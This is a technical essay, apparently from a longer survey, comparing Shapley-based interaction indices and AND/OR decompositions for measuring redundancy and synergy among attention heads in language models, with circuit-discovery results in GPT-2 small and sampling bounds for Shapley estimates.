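The Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same total weight, as the Shapley value does:

I(T) = Σ over S without T of [|S|! (n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |T| + 1)!] × Δ(T | S)

Grabisch and Roubens use a recursive axiom to distinguish the Shapley interaction index from other interaction indices. Under this axiom, the index for heads i and j is i's Shapley value when j is on in every coalition, minus i's Shapley value when j is off in every coalition.

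The Banzhaf interaction index gives every individual context the same weight:

I(T) = [1 / 2^(n − |T|)] × Σ over S without T of Δ(T | S)

The Banzhaf interaction index satisfies the same recursive axiom as the Shapley interaction index, but starts from Banzhaf values. It also satisfies a version of 2-efficiency, so when two players merge, the merged player's interaction with any third player is the sum of the two players' separate interactions with that third player.

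Neither index's scores sum to the total performance, v(N) − v(∅). The Shapley values of single heads already sum to this total, so any nonzero pair scores are extra. The total is 1 in both the AND game and the OR game. In the AND game, the heads score 0.5 each and the pair scores 1, so the scores sum to 2. In the OR game, the heads again score 0.5 each but the pair scores −1, so the scores sum to 0.

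Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, wanted scores that do add up. Their index requires a maximum group size k, called the order:

- For a group smaller than k, the score is its Möbius term, a(T).
- For a group of size k, the score is (k/n) × Σ over S without T of Δ(T | S) / (n − 1 choose |S|).

The second formula comes from switching the players on in a random order and evaluating Δ at the set of players that joined before any member of T. At order 1 this is the Shapley value. The index is the only one that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy, efficiency and the interaction distribution axiom. Under the last axiom, a group smaller than k gets no credit for a unanimity game that needs more members. At order 2, each pair keeps its own Möbius term, and the term of each larger group is split equally among the pairs inside it.

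*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that the scores add up to the total under any distribution over orderings, not just the uniform one. A researcher could therefore admit only orderings that follow the network's layers. In the simplified IOI circuit, the S-inhibition head would then join first. Its pair score with each name mover would be +1, and the two name movers' pair score would be −1, which describes the circuit clearly. With all orderings equally likely, the scores are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3.

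Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, begin instead from prediction. If E(T) is the score of group T, the scores should allow us to estimate the performance of any coalition by adding up the groups inside it. They choose the scores that minimise

Σ over S of μ(S) × [v(S) − Σ over T inside S, |T| ≤ k, of E(T)]²

where μ(S) is proportional to (n − 1) / [(n choose |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]. The estimates must also be exact when every player is off and when every player is on, which makes the scores sum to the total. Tsai and colleagues prove that, among indices defined by a fit of this kind, Faith-Shap is the only one that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. Order 1 again gives the Shapley value, which is therefore the best purely additive description of v under these weights.

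The Faith-Banzhaf variant weights every coalition equally and drops the two exact conditions. It satisfies 2-efficiency, but its scores need not sum to the total.

| Index | What sets it apart | Sums to the total? | Best fit to v? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | Recursive axiom, from Shapley values | No | No |
| Banzhaf interaction | Recursive axiom and 2-efficiency | No | Only in its top-order scores, which equal Faith-Banzhaf's |
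| Shapley-Taylor | Interaction distribution axiom | Yes | No |
| Faith-Shap | Weighted fit and efficiency | Yes | Yes, under Shapley weights |
| Faith-Banzhaf | Unweighted fit and 2-efficiency | No | Yes, with all coalitions equal |

### The majority vote

In the majority game, the second difference for heads A and B depends on whether the third head is running. Without the third head, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, because a majority requires both A and B. With the third head, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either A or B completes the majority.

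The table gives the total weight each index puts on contexts of size c, for a pair in a game of n players. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap are computed at order 2.

| Index | Weight on size c | Weights for n = 3 | Majority pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/(n − 1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | (n − 2 choose c) / 2^(n−2) | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2(n − 1 − c) / [n(n − 1)] | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |
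| Faith-Shap | 6(c + 1)(n − 1 − c) / [(n − 1)n(n + 1)] | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the pairs' score of zero a defect of the Shapley interaction index, because a majority vote is "all about interaction". Their own index gives each head 0 and each pair 1/3, so it attributes all of the performance to pairs. They also find the Shapley interaction index's score of −2 for the triple unintuitive, although that score is the triple's Möbius term.

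The complaint is fair if a reader takes Faith-Shap's pair score of 0 to mean that the heads do not interact. But Shapley-Taylor's pair score of 1/3 is misleading too, because it suggests that the heads complement each other and does not show that any one of them is dispensable. The Shapley-Taylor scores also predict v less accurately. They add up to 1/3 for a coalition of two heads, whose real performance is 1. Faith-Shap gives each head 1/3 and each pair 0, so it estimates 1/3 for one head and 2/3 for two. Summed over all eight coalitions, the squared error is 4/3 for Shapley-Taylor and 2/3 for Faith-Shap. Faith-Banzhaf lowers it to 1/2 with scores of 1/2 per head and a starting value of −1/4, but it estimates the intact model's performance at 1.25 instead of 1.

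The cancellation also occurs in larger groups of heads. Suppose that any m of ten heads suffice, where m is between 2 and 9. A pair's second difference is then +1 when exactly m − 2 of the other heads are running, −1 when exactly m − 1 are, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction index gives the +1 and −1 cases the same total weight, so it is zero for every such m.

| Pair score | Any 2 of 10 suffice | Any 9 of 10 suffice |
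|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | −0.027 | +0.027 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | +0.022 | +0.022 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −0.042 | +0.042 |

One of these networks can lose eight heads without harm, while the other can lose only one. Yet every head has a Shapley value of 0.1 in both networks, and the pairwise Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices are also the same. The Banzhaf and Faith-Shap scores do differ, but they are so small that noise would hide them in a real experiment.

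Averaging therefore cannot distinguish a pair that never interacts from a pair whose redundancy in some contexts offsets its synergy in others. Aghilar and colleagues record each pair's redundancy and synergy separately to avoid this problem, and prove that no single signed score can replace both.

The size of the scores also depends on the index. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider three features that contribute 1 each, plus a bonus c when all three are present. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair c/3, which divides the bonus exactly. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, so the pairs together get 1.5 times the bonus. Subtracting half of each pair's score from the score of each member restores the correct total, and *SHAP-IQ* (2023) lists an index of this kind as n-Shapley values. By this formula each feature scores 1 − c/6 (Dhamdhere and colleagues write 1 − c/3, which does not add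 up to the total), so a large enough bonus makes a helpful feature's own score negative.

Tsai and colleagues give a counterexample to Shapley-Taylor. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each worker adds 1 to the total, but each pair subtracts 0.1 because the two get in each other's way. One would expect a pair score near −0.1, and Faith-Shap gives −0.091, but Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1. It fixes each worker's individual score at 0, because one person alone achieves nothing, so the pair scores have to add up to the whole total. If each pair subtracts 0.2 instead, the total and every Shapley-Taylor score fall to zero. Faith-Shap is closer in both cases, but it gives each worker an individual score of 0.95 for work that nobody could do alone.

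For redundant heads, I would judge the indices more by how they weight contexts than by their axioms. Shapley-Taylor puts three quarters of its weight on contexts in which fewer than half of the other heads are running. With 144 heads, it gives about 0.01% of its weight to the context in which all the others are running, compared with 0.7% under the Shapley interaction index. Redundancy between a name mover and its backup is unlikely to appear when most of the model is switched off, because both depend on earlier heads. Faith-Shap concentrates on contexts of middling size. None of the indices gives much weight to the nearly intact model, so I would report the second difference there separately, which takes only two single ablations and one joint one.

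Testing every group soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 487,344 triples of heads, and Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEX* that the number of candidate groups of size k among n components grows as n^k. For long inputs, Dhamdhere and colleagues first picked out the influential features with a gradient-based score, then computed interactions only among those. With heads, this shortcut could discard the dormant backups before any interactions are computed.

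### The sign of redundancy

So far a negative pair score has meant redundancy, because v measures performance. Many experiments record damage instead, the performance lost by ablating a group T:

D(T) = v(N) − v(N without T)

Grabisch and colleagues call this function the dual of v. Using it reverses the sign of a pair's second difference.

| Quantity | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Second difference of performance | −1 | +1 |
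| Damage from ablating A | 0 | 1 |
| Damage from ablating B | 0 | 1 |
| Damage from ablating both | 1 | 1 |
| Joint damage minus the sum | +1 | −1 |

On performance, then, redundancy is negative and synergy positive. On damage, redundancy is positive and synergy negative.

Gong and colleagues measured damage on the IOI task. The joint drop for the name movers and their backups is 1.30, while their separate drops sum to 0.67, and the excess of 0.63 is redundancy. The three name movers alone show no redundancy, since their joint drop of 0.28 is close to the sum of their separate drops, 0.30. The redundancy in the intact model is therefore between the name movers and their backups. A random set of the same size was roughly additive.

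*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) uses the same convention for MLP layers in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a range of years with a later year. Ablating MLP1 lowers the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. The paper concludes that the two layers overlap in function. MLP0 has a negative score with each of the next three layers, as expected if those layers rely on its output.

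Other papers use "redundancy" for the opposite result. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) ablated attention heads and a set of influential neurons, which they call anchors, in medical language models. In AlphaMed-8B, ablating the heads alone caused a drop of 5.557 and ablating the neurons alone caused a drop of 2.071, a total of 7.628. Ablating both together caused a drop of only 5.822. They call the shortfall of 1.806 "pronounced head–anchor redundancy". But this is the pattern of the AND game, in which the heads and neurons depend on each other and either ablation already destroys much of what the other would have destroyed. Shreyas and colleagues caution that they measured each model only once.

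*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies a network that classifies jets of particles, likewise calls joint damage below the sum the "expected signature of redundancy". It attributes this to one head partly compensating when the other is off. But compensation would reduce the damage from each single ablation and not from the joint ablation, so the joint damage should exceed the sum.

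A third example is *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), about a network trained on data from individual cells. It cites ablations of 20 pairs of related features as evidence of redundancy. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the individual effects for every pair, with a median ratio of 0.74. The features may well carry similar information, but these ablations do not show that one can replace the other.

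The confusion probably comes from using the same rule for adding and removing components. If adding components to an empty model produces a joint gain smaller than the sum of their individual gains, this indicates redundancy, as in the OR game, where 1 is less than 1 + 1. But a joint loss smaller than the sum of the individual losses indicates synergy when removing components from an intact model.

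Joint damage can be less than the sum of the individual damages even without synergy, because accuracy cannot fall below zero. If ablating either of two independent heads removes most of a model's accuracy, ablating both cannot remove twice as much. *ApproxBrain* (2026) finds a strongly negative damage score for one pair of neurons in a simulated walking circuit, and describes it as consistent with a serial pathway but not enough to establish one.

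The sign can also depend on how a paper scales its index. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) measures gains as features are added, as a second difference of performance does, but it assigns +1 to perfect redundancy, for which the second difference is negative. The safest way to interpret any of these results is to compare the joint effect with the two separate effects and check whether the experimenter added or removed components.

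For most of the indices, changing the sign of a pair's performance score gives its damage score. Ablating i and j when a set S is already ablated is the same comparison as restoring them while every other component outside S is running, so small contexts for damage correspond to large contexts for performance, and vice versa. The Shapley interaction index, the Banzhaf interaction index and order-2 Faith-Shap give matching small and large contexts equal weight, so their pair scores only change sign. Scores for triples keep their sign.

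Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to small contexts, so its pair scores do not translate in this way. In the majority vote, ablating one head causes no damage and ablating any two causes a damage of 1, so the damage function has the same values as the performance function. Shapley-Taylor therefore gives each pair +1/3 on both. By the usual conventions, a positive score means synergy when the researcher measures performance and redundancy when the researcher measures damage, so the same three heads are classified differently depending on the measure.

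## Decomposing behaviour into AND and OR terms

An interaction index averages a group's second differences over many contexts, so opposite effects can cancel. Möbius terms avoid this because together they reproduce v exactly. But each Möbius term is an AND interaction, which contributes only when its whole group is running. AND interactions describe substitutes badly.

Suppose any one of three heads A, B and C can do a job worth 1. In AND terms, performance is

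A + B + C − AB − AC − BC + ABC

where each letter is 1 if that head is running and 0 if it is off. The single heads count the job up to three times, the pairs correct for this, and the triple corrects the correction. A group of n substitutes needs 2^n − 1 such terms. They all have the same size, so none is small enough to leave out. With eight substitutes, keeping only the single heads and the pairs would predict a performance of 8 − 28 = −20 for the intact model. Adding the triples would change the prediction to 36. The true value is 1.

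The terms for large groups are also the hardest to measure. A term for k heads adds and subtracts 2^k values of v. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) points out that if each value has an independent random error, the variance of the term is 2^k times the variance of one measurement. For a group of eight heads, the typical error is 16 times that of one measurement.

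### OR terms are Möbius terms of damage

An OR interaction contributes when at least one member of its group is present. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, give the example of a film review containing the words "boring" and "disappointing", where either word is enough to make the review negative. For any non-empty group T, their formula is

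I_OR(T) = −Σ over L inside T of (−1)^(|T| − |L|) × v(N without L)

and the terms add up to performance as follows:

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ over T sharing a member with S of I_OR(T)

The note misprints the AND formula, with v(S) in the sum where v(L) belongs. As printed, it would make every AND term zero except the one for the empty set. The OR formula is correct, and it follows from the damage function D(L) = v(N) − v(N without L). The Möbius term of D for the group T is

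Σ over L inside T of (−1)^(|T| − |L|) × [v(N) − v(N without L)]

The value v(N) appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign, so it cancels, leaving I_OR(T). An OR interaction is therefore the AND formula applied to damage. The AND formula fits because a group of substitutes fails only when every member is off, which is an AND condition.

The OR term for a single head is its removal effect. For a pair, it is the damage from ablating both heads together minus the sum of the damages from ablating each alone. In the example with three substitutes, only ablating all three does any damage, so a single OR term of 1 replaces the seven AND terms.

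OR terms also suit the primary head P and its dormant backup B, which provides 90% of P's effect when P is off. The AND terms are 1 for P, 0.9 for B and −0.9 for the pair. The OR terms are 0.1 for P, 0 for B and 0.9 for the pair, so only P can supply a tenth of the performance, and either head can supply the rest.

Damage measurements on the IOI task contain sums of OR terms, which Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation relies on. Ablating the three name movers and eight backups together did 0.63 more damage than the eleven separate ablations combined. This excess is the sum of the OR terms for all 2,036 groups of two or more of these heads. It shows that there is redundancy among the heads, but not which groups account for it.

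OR terms have the opposite weakness to AND terms. If a behaviour needs all of A, B and C, one AND term describes it, but the OR description takes seven terms with alternating signs. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains the symmetry by noting that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the present and masked states swapped.

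### Splitting performance into two parts

A network may contain both patterns. Suppose A and B together do one job worth 1, and either C or D can do another. AND terms alone need four terms for this, and so do OR terms alone, but one AND term for A and B plus one OR term for C and D is enough. Li and Zhang look for such mixtures with the following procedure:

1. Measure v(S) for all 2^n coalitions.
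2. Split each value into v_and(S) = ½v(S) + γ(S) and v_or(S) = ½v(S) − γ(S), where γ(S) is an adjustable number.
3. Compute AND terms from v_and and OR terms from v_or.
4. Adjust all the γ(S) to make Σ|I_AND(T)| + Σ|I_OR(T)| as small as possible.
5. Keep the terms above a threshold and treat the rest as noise.

Step 4 resembles the LASSO, a regression method that penalises the absolute size of its coefficients and so pushes many of them to zero. Li and Zhang also let the procedure alter each measured value by up to 5% of v(N) − v(∅), so that noise does not produce spurious large-group terms. This could also erase small real effects, such as the 5% drop in logit difference that Wang and colleagues found when they ablated all three name movers.

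The procedure runs the model on every coalition of players, so its users keep the number of players small. Ten players require 1,024 runs for each prompt, while the 26 heads of the IOI circuit would require about 67 million.

There are about twice as many terms as measurements, so the measurements cannot determine the split between AND and OR terms. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) proves that the terms reproduce every measured output under any split, and treats this exact match as partial support for reading the terms as the model's inference patterns. But the match is no reason to prefer one split over another. For a single player, the AND term and the OR term are the same function, because "all of A" and "any of A" mean the same thing.

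The choice between splits therefore depends only on the preference for a small total. This preference works well if the behaviour is a sum of separate jobs, each done by a pure AND group or a pure OR group. It works less well if one kind of group is nested inside the other, as in the simplified IOI circuit, which needs an S-inhibition head H and either of two name movers, M1 and M2.

| Game | AND terms only: number (total size) | OR terms only: number (total size) | Smallest total size of any mixture |
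|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three heads | 7 (7) | 1 (1) | 1 |
| All of three heads | 1 (1) | 7 (7) | 1 |
| Primary head and backup | 3 (2.8) | 2 (1) | 1 |
| H and either name mover | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 |
| Majority of three heads | 4 (5) | 4 (5) | 5 |

In the first three games, the smallest total picks out the natural description. In the last two it does not, because the pure AND and pure OR descriptions tie. For the simplified IOI circuit, the tied descriptions are:

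- AND terms of +1 for H with M1, +1 for H with M2, and −1 for all three heads.
- OR terms of +1 for H alone, +1 for M1 with M2, and −1 for all three heads.

The OR version represents the name movers as substitutes, whereas the AND version pairs each with H, and their redundancy appears only in the negative triple term.

In both examples, mixing AND and OR terms cannot give a smaller total size than using either kind alone. For a three-player game with v(∅) = 0, a lower bound comes from twice the sum of v over the three pairs, minus twice its sum over the three single players, minus v(N). Expanding this quantity into AND and OR terms gives every term exactly once, with a plus or a minus sign, so the total size of the terms is at least the quantity's absolute value. The quantity is 4 − 0 − 1 = 3 for the simplified IOI circuit and 6 − 0 − 1 = 5 for the majority vote.

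Any blend of two tied descriptions has the same total. Li and Zhang usually start the search with every γ(S) at zero, which gives half of the AND description plus half of the OR description. For the simplified IOI circuit, this starting point has six half-sized terms and already has the smallest possible total, so the search could stop there even though three terms are enough. For small groups of heads, it would be safer to report the pure AND terms and the pure OR terms side by side, since both sets are unique and neither needs an optimiser.

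Nested circuits also complicate a finding about legal language models. The 2024 paper applied the procedure to ten phrases from each legal case and found that positive and negative terms cancelled more than 60% of the total effect. It interprets this cancellation as ambiguity in the models' judgments. By the same measure, the simplified IOI circuit has a cancellation of 67% and the majority vote 80%, although neither rule is ambiguous. Some of the cancellation in the legal models could come from ordinary logic that is awkward to express as a sum of AND and OR terms.

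### How many terms a network needs

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which includes Li, argues that surprisingly few terms are needed to describe a trained network's behaviour. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) computed AND terms for networks that classify text, images and tabular data. For most of these networks, 10 to 100 terms were enough to approximate the output on an input and on its masked versions.

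They also trained five-layer networks on functions they had written, so they knew which groups of variables were correct. The largest AND terms matched these groups with an overlap of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.87 for the Shapley interaction index. This is good evidence that Möbius terms recover such groups when a network has learned them, but weaker evidence about networks that learned something else.

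The sparsity the group reports also depends partly on its choice of baselines. Ren, Li and colleagues note that different baselines give different numbers of large terms, and they tuned the baselines, within a narrow range around the average, to make the terms sparser.

Ren, Gao and colleagues then proved a bound on the number of large AND terms under three conditions:

- No term involves more than M of the n variables, where M is less than n.
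- The average output does not fall as the number of unmasked variables rises.
- The average output falls slowly under masking. With m′ variables unmasked, it is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m unmasked, for some constant p.

"Output" means the gain over a fully masked input. Under these conditions, among terms of a given size, the number with magnitude above a threshold τ grows at most in proportion to n^(p + δ) / (τ|η|). Here η is the share of those terms' total magnitude that remains after positive and negative terms cancel, and δ is a correction to the exponent.

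They tested the bound on three language models with 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each sentence as the players. A term counted as large if its size was at least 5% of the largest term's.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences meeting the second condition | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Average number of large terms, out of 1,024 | 28.7 | 50.5 | 30.1 |
| Average upper bound from the theorem | 197.8 | 293.2 | 184.2 |

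The value of p was typically between 0.9 and 1.5. Sentences that failed the second condition had more large terms, averaging 43 to 80 depending on the model, but still far fewer than 1,024. The theorem's bound was about six times too high, so the measured sparsity is more convincing than the theorem.

The theorem gives the least protection when components are redundant. Suppose any one of eight players can do a job worth 1 and two other players are idle. No term involves more than eight of the ten players, so the first condition holds. The average output is 0.8 with one random player running and rises to 1 as more are added, so the other two conditions also hold, with p = 1. Yet the decomposition has 255 nonzero AND terms, all equal in magnitude. The theorem permits this because the three conditions do not keep δ small.

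Ren, Gao and colleagues list large OR relationships among their exceptions, giving the example of a network that recognises the sky from any one of many blue patches. They write that such a network breaks the first condition. This is true if M is small, but in their experiments M was 9 out of 10, which excludes only the single term containing every word.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues report that the number of large terms grows roughly as n^1.9 to n^2.2. They argue that the proof extends to OR terms, since swapping the present and masked states turns AND terms into OR terms and vice versa. After the swap, however, the proof's three conditions must hold for damage. The third would require that ablating a few players does a fair share of the total damage, which is not the case in a redundant group. A single OR term may still describe such a group, but this does not follow from the proof.

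### From words to attention heads

The players in all these studies are pieces of the input, such as words, phrases, image patches, table entries or clusters of points, rather than heads or neurons. The formulas work for any players, but the sparsity results may not hold when the players are network components.

Ren, Gao and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task rather than to the network's architecture or weights, because a good classifier has to work on partly hidden inputs, so its confidence changes smoothly as more of an image or sentence is hidden. Ordinary training does not require a network to work with missing heads in the same way. Dropout comes closest, but it does not usually switch off whole heads, and some models are trained without it.

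The results apply to heads only if the same three conditions hold when a researcher ablates heads. First, performance must not depend on large groups of substitutes, unless OR terms account for them. Second, average performance must rise with the number of running heads. This is less certain because negative name movers lower the right answer's score. Third, performance must decline gently as heads are removed. With p = 1.5, a model with half of its heads running must keep at least 35% of its performance on average. The performance of Ghorbani and Zou's image classifier fell to almost nothing once enough filters were off, which suggests a much steeper decline.

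A researcher can check the last two conditions with little compute by ablating random sets of heads of each size and plotting average performance. The first condition is harder to check, because testing directly for large terms requires the measurements that sparsity is supposed to make unnecessary.

Even a sparse result might leave many terms. If the number of terms grew as n^1.9 to n^2.2, GPT-2 small's 144 heads would give about 13,000 to 56,000 terms, before any constant factor. This is tiny compared with 2^144, but too many to read as an explanation.

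Unlike the word at a given position, a head is the same component on every prompt, so researchers can average a head group's AND term over prompts. The result is the group's AND term for average performance. These averages may be less sparse than the terms for individual prompts if different prompts rely on different groups.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates between components

Chen and colleagues avoid the exponential computation by measuring only single changes. For a single component, the removal effect is the OR term and the restoration effect is the AND term. Comparing noising with denoising is therefore close to comparing the single-component OR and AND terms, although denoising copies in an activation from a clean run.

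The players here are edges rather than whole components. An edge carries the output of one component, the sender, to the input of another, the receiver. To ablate an edge, a researcher gives the receiver a value from a corrupted prompt while the sender's other receivers still get the normal value. A gate is a receiver together with the edges that feed it.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the gates with a small transformer in which two heads write to one receiver. Each head outputs 0 when ablated and 1 when running, except in the ADDER gate, where one head outputs 1.5 when running. The receiver adds the two outputs to get x, then applies a function built from ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

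| Gate | Receiver computes | Both heads on | One head on | Both heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Noising starts with both heads on and switches one off, which doesn't change the OR gate's output. Denoising starts with both heads off and switches one on, which doesn't change the AND gate's output. Comparing the edges each method finds therefore reveals the type of gate.

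What a search finds in practice also depends on its method. Chen and colleagues compared three:

- ACDC is a greedy search that tests edges one after another.
- EAP estimates the effect of every edge from gradients while all the other edges stay intact.
- Edge Pruning learns a mask over all the edges at once.

With noising, ACDC and Edge Pruning each keep one of the two edges in an OR gate, while EAP keeps neither. The order of testing determines which edge ACDC keeps, and the starting values of the mask determine which one Edge Pruning keeps.

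A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's output on its own, and one edge from each OR gate is enough for this. Chen and colleagues measure completeness by deleting the circuit from the model and checking how much the model's performance drops. If the circuit includes only one of two substitute edges, the other stays in the model and still produces the behaviour. The smallest complete circuit therefore needs every OR edge, but only one edge from each AND gate.

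### Results in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on three tasks: IOI, completing a range of years with a later year ("greater-than"), and choosing a pronoun that agrees with its subject, such as "themselves" for "many girls". They compared noising circuits with combined circuits, which use both noising and denoising, at six sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. Deleting a combined circuit generally did more damage than deleting a noising circuit of the same size. The gap was largest for EAP, as expected of a method that misses OR gates entirely.

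The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair of circuits disagreed, a measure called the Hamming distance. For circuits of 1,000 edges, combining the two interventions lowered the average distance by these amounts:

| Search method | IOI | Greater-than | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
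| ACDC | 21.8 | 23.6 | 19.7 |
| EAP | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Edge Pruning | 89.6 | 97.5 | 108.2 |

Chen and colleagues report only these differences, not the distances, so it is unclear what fraction of the disagreement was eliminated. Two circuits of 1,000 edges can disagree on up to 2,000 edges, so the largest reduction in the table is about 5% of that maximum.

The reduction for Edge Pruning may also have a simpler cause than the recovery of OR gates. Its combined circuit comes from averaging two separately learned masks, one for noising and one for denoising, and the average of two noisy results tends to be more stable than either result, whatever they contain. Averaging two noising masks from different seeds would have been a useful control.

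The most informative result is that OR gates almost always joined senders with the same role, while AND gates usually joined senders with different roles. Chen and colleagues found this using ACDC on the IOI task, after labelling each component with the role that Wang and colleagues had given it. For example, several induction heads feed an S-inhibition head through an OR gate, and several S-inhibition heads feed a backup name mover in the same way. An AND gate joins the S-inhibition and induction heads that feed a name mover. This is what one would expect if OR edges are real substitutes, and the labels come from an earlier study that did not use the gates.

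The three name movers feed the output through an ADDER gate. This agrees with Gong and colleagues' finding that the damage from ablating all three together is close to the sum of the damage from ablating each one separately. But the gate does not reveal the redundancy between name movers and backups. Ablating only the edge from a name mover to the output leaves its edge to the backup intact, so the backup may not detect the ablation and may stay inactive. Edge ablation can therefore separate a head's direct contribution from self-repair, but it can also miss the self-repair.

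### What the gate labels depend on

The set comparison works only if the noising and denoising circuits are equally inclusive. If the denoising circuit is too small, it leaves out some ADDER edges, and the comparison mislabels them as AND edges. If it is too large, the comparison mislabels ADDER edges as OR edges. Chen and colleagues varied the size of the denoising circuit from 60 to 140 edges against a noising circuit of 100, and found acceptable results when the sizes were about equal. They then assumed equal sizes throughout.

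The noising circuit contains the AND and ADDER edges, and the denoising circuit contains the OR and ADDER edges. If we assume that both circuits have the same number of edges, there must be as many AND edges as OR edges, however redundant the network is. The near-equal counts that Chen and colleagues report for ACDC may partly reflect this assumption. EAP and Edge Pruning gave different proportions, so the counts are not a reliable measure of how redundant GPT-2 small is.

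The combined circuits are also no more faithful than noising circuits overall, although EAP's did improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the practical benefit hard to demonstrate and describe their contribution as largely theoretical. Their theory predicts equal faithfulness for ACDC and Edge Pruning, since a second substitute adds nothing while the first is working. The combined circuits should be more useful for removing a behaviour, which requires finding all the routes that support it.

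Comparing noising and denoising still cannot identify a majority vote, and with a greedy search it can give the wrong label. Suppose ACDC tests voters A, B and C in that order. With noising, it discards A and keeps B and C. With denoising, restoring A has no effect. ACDC leaves A restored and then finds that restoring either B or C changes the output. Both searches keep only B and C, so the comparison labels them as an ADDER gate, meaning two independent contributors. Ablating B and C separately and then together in the intact model would reveal the mistake, because neither ablation alone does any damage but the joint one destroys the behaviour.

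## Estimating Shapley values by sampling coalitions

An exact Shapley value requires computing v for every coalition. Ten heads have 2^10 = 1,024 coalitions, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10^43, so exact calculation works only for small sets of players. *Circuit Fingerprints* treats each head as a separate game with three players: its queries, keys and values. Each game has 8 coalitions, so all of GPT-2 small takes only 1,152. Queries get most of the credit in name movers, and keys get most of it in S-inhibition heads.

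For larger sets of players, researchers estimate the Shapley value from a sample of coalitions.

### Permutation sampling

The Shapley value is an average over orderings, so the average over a random sample of orderings estimates it. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, set out the standard procedure. For attention heads, it works as follows:

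1. Put the heads in a random order.
2. Ablate all of them and measure performance.
3. Restore them one at a time in that order, measuring performance after each.
4. Record the change when each head comes back as its contribution.
5. Repeat with new random orders, and average each head's contributions.

Adding 144 heads one at a time in a given order produces 145 coalitions, including the empty one. The empty and full coalitions are the same for every ordering, so each ordering after the first takes 143 new measurements and gives one contribution for every head. Each measurement requires running the model on a batch of prompts.

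The contributions in a single ordering always add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates satisfy efficiency however small the sample is. With a small sample, though, the individual shares can still be badly wrong. In the OR game, for example, a single ordering gives all the credit to whichever head comes first.

### How many orderings are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, using only the range of the values. If a head's contributions span a range r, then after m orderings

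P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε² / r²)

This covers one head. The chance that at least one of n estimates is off by ε or more is at most the sum of the n separate chances, a step that *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) uses for training data. The step is valid even though all the heads share the same orderings. To keep the total chance of failure below δ, we need

m ≥ r² ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²)

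Suppose every contribution lies between −1 and 1, so r = 2. For an error of at most 0.05 on all 144 heads with 95% confidence, m must be at least 4 × ln(5,760) / 0.005, or about 6,900 orderings. Each ordering takes 143 measurements, so the total is roughly a million evaluations of v. A single head would need about 2,950 orderings, so covering all 144 takes little more than twice as many.

| Largest error allowed | Orderings | Evaluations of v |
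|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,700 | 250,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,900 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 173,000 | 25 million |
| 0.005 | 693,000 | 99 million |

By this standard, sampling is not worth it for 16 players or fewer, because measuring every coalition takes fewer evaluations.

An error of 0.05 is also large relative to the average Shapley value, which is only 0.007 if ablating all 144 heads lowers performance by 1. A head that is one of eight substitutes has a value of 0.125 and would stand out clearly from an idle head. But if the 26 heads of the IOI circuit shared the credit equally, each would have a value of 0.038, and the bound could not guarantee that any of them differs from zero.

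### Why fewer orderings usually suffice

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which a head contributes +1 in half of the orderings and −1 in the other half. Most heads vary much less. Maleki and colleagues also give a bound for a head whose contributions have a known variance σ²:

m ≥ σ² / (δε²)

For one head, again with an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this gives:

| Head | Variance of its contributions | Orderings needed |
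|---|---|---|
| Contributes the same in every context | 0 | 1 |
| Contributions with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 0.01 | 80 |
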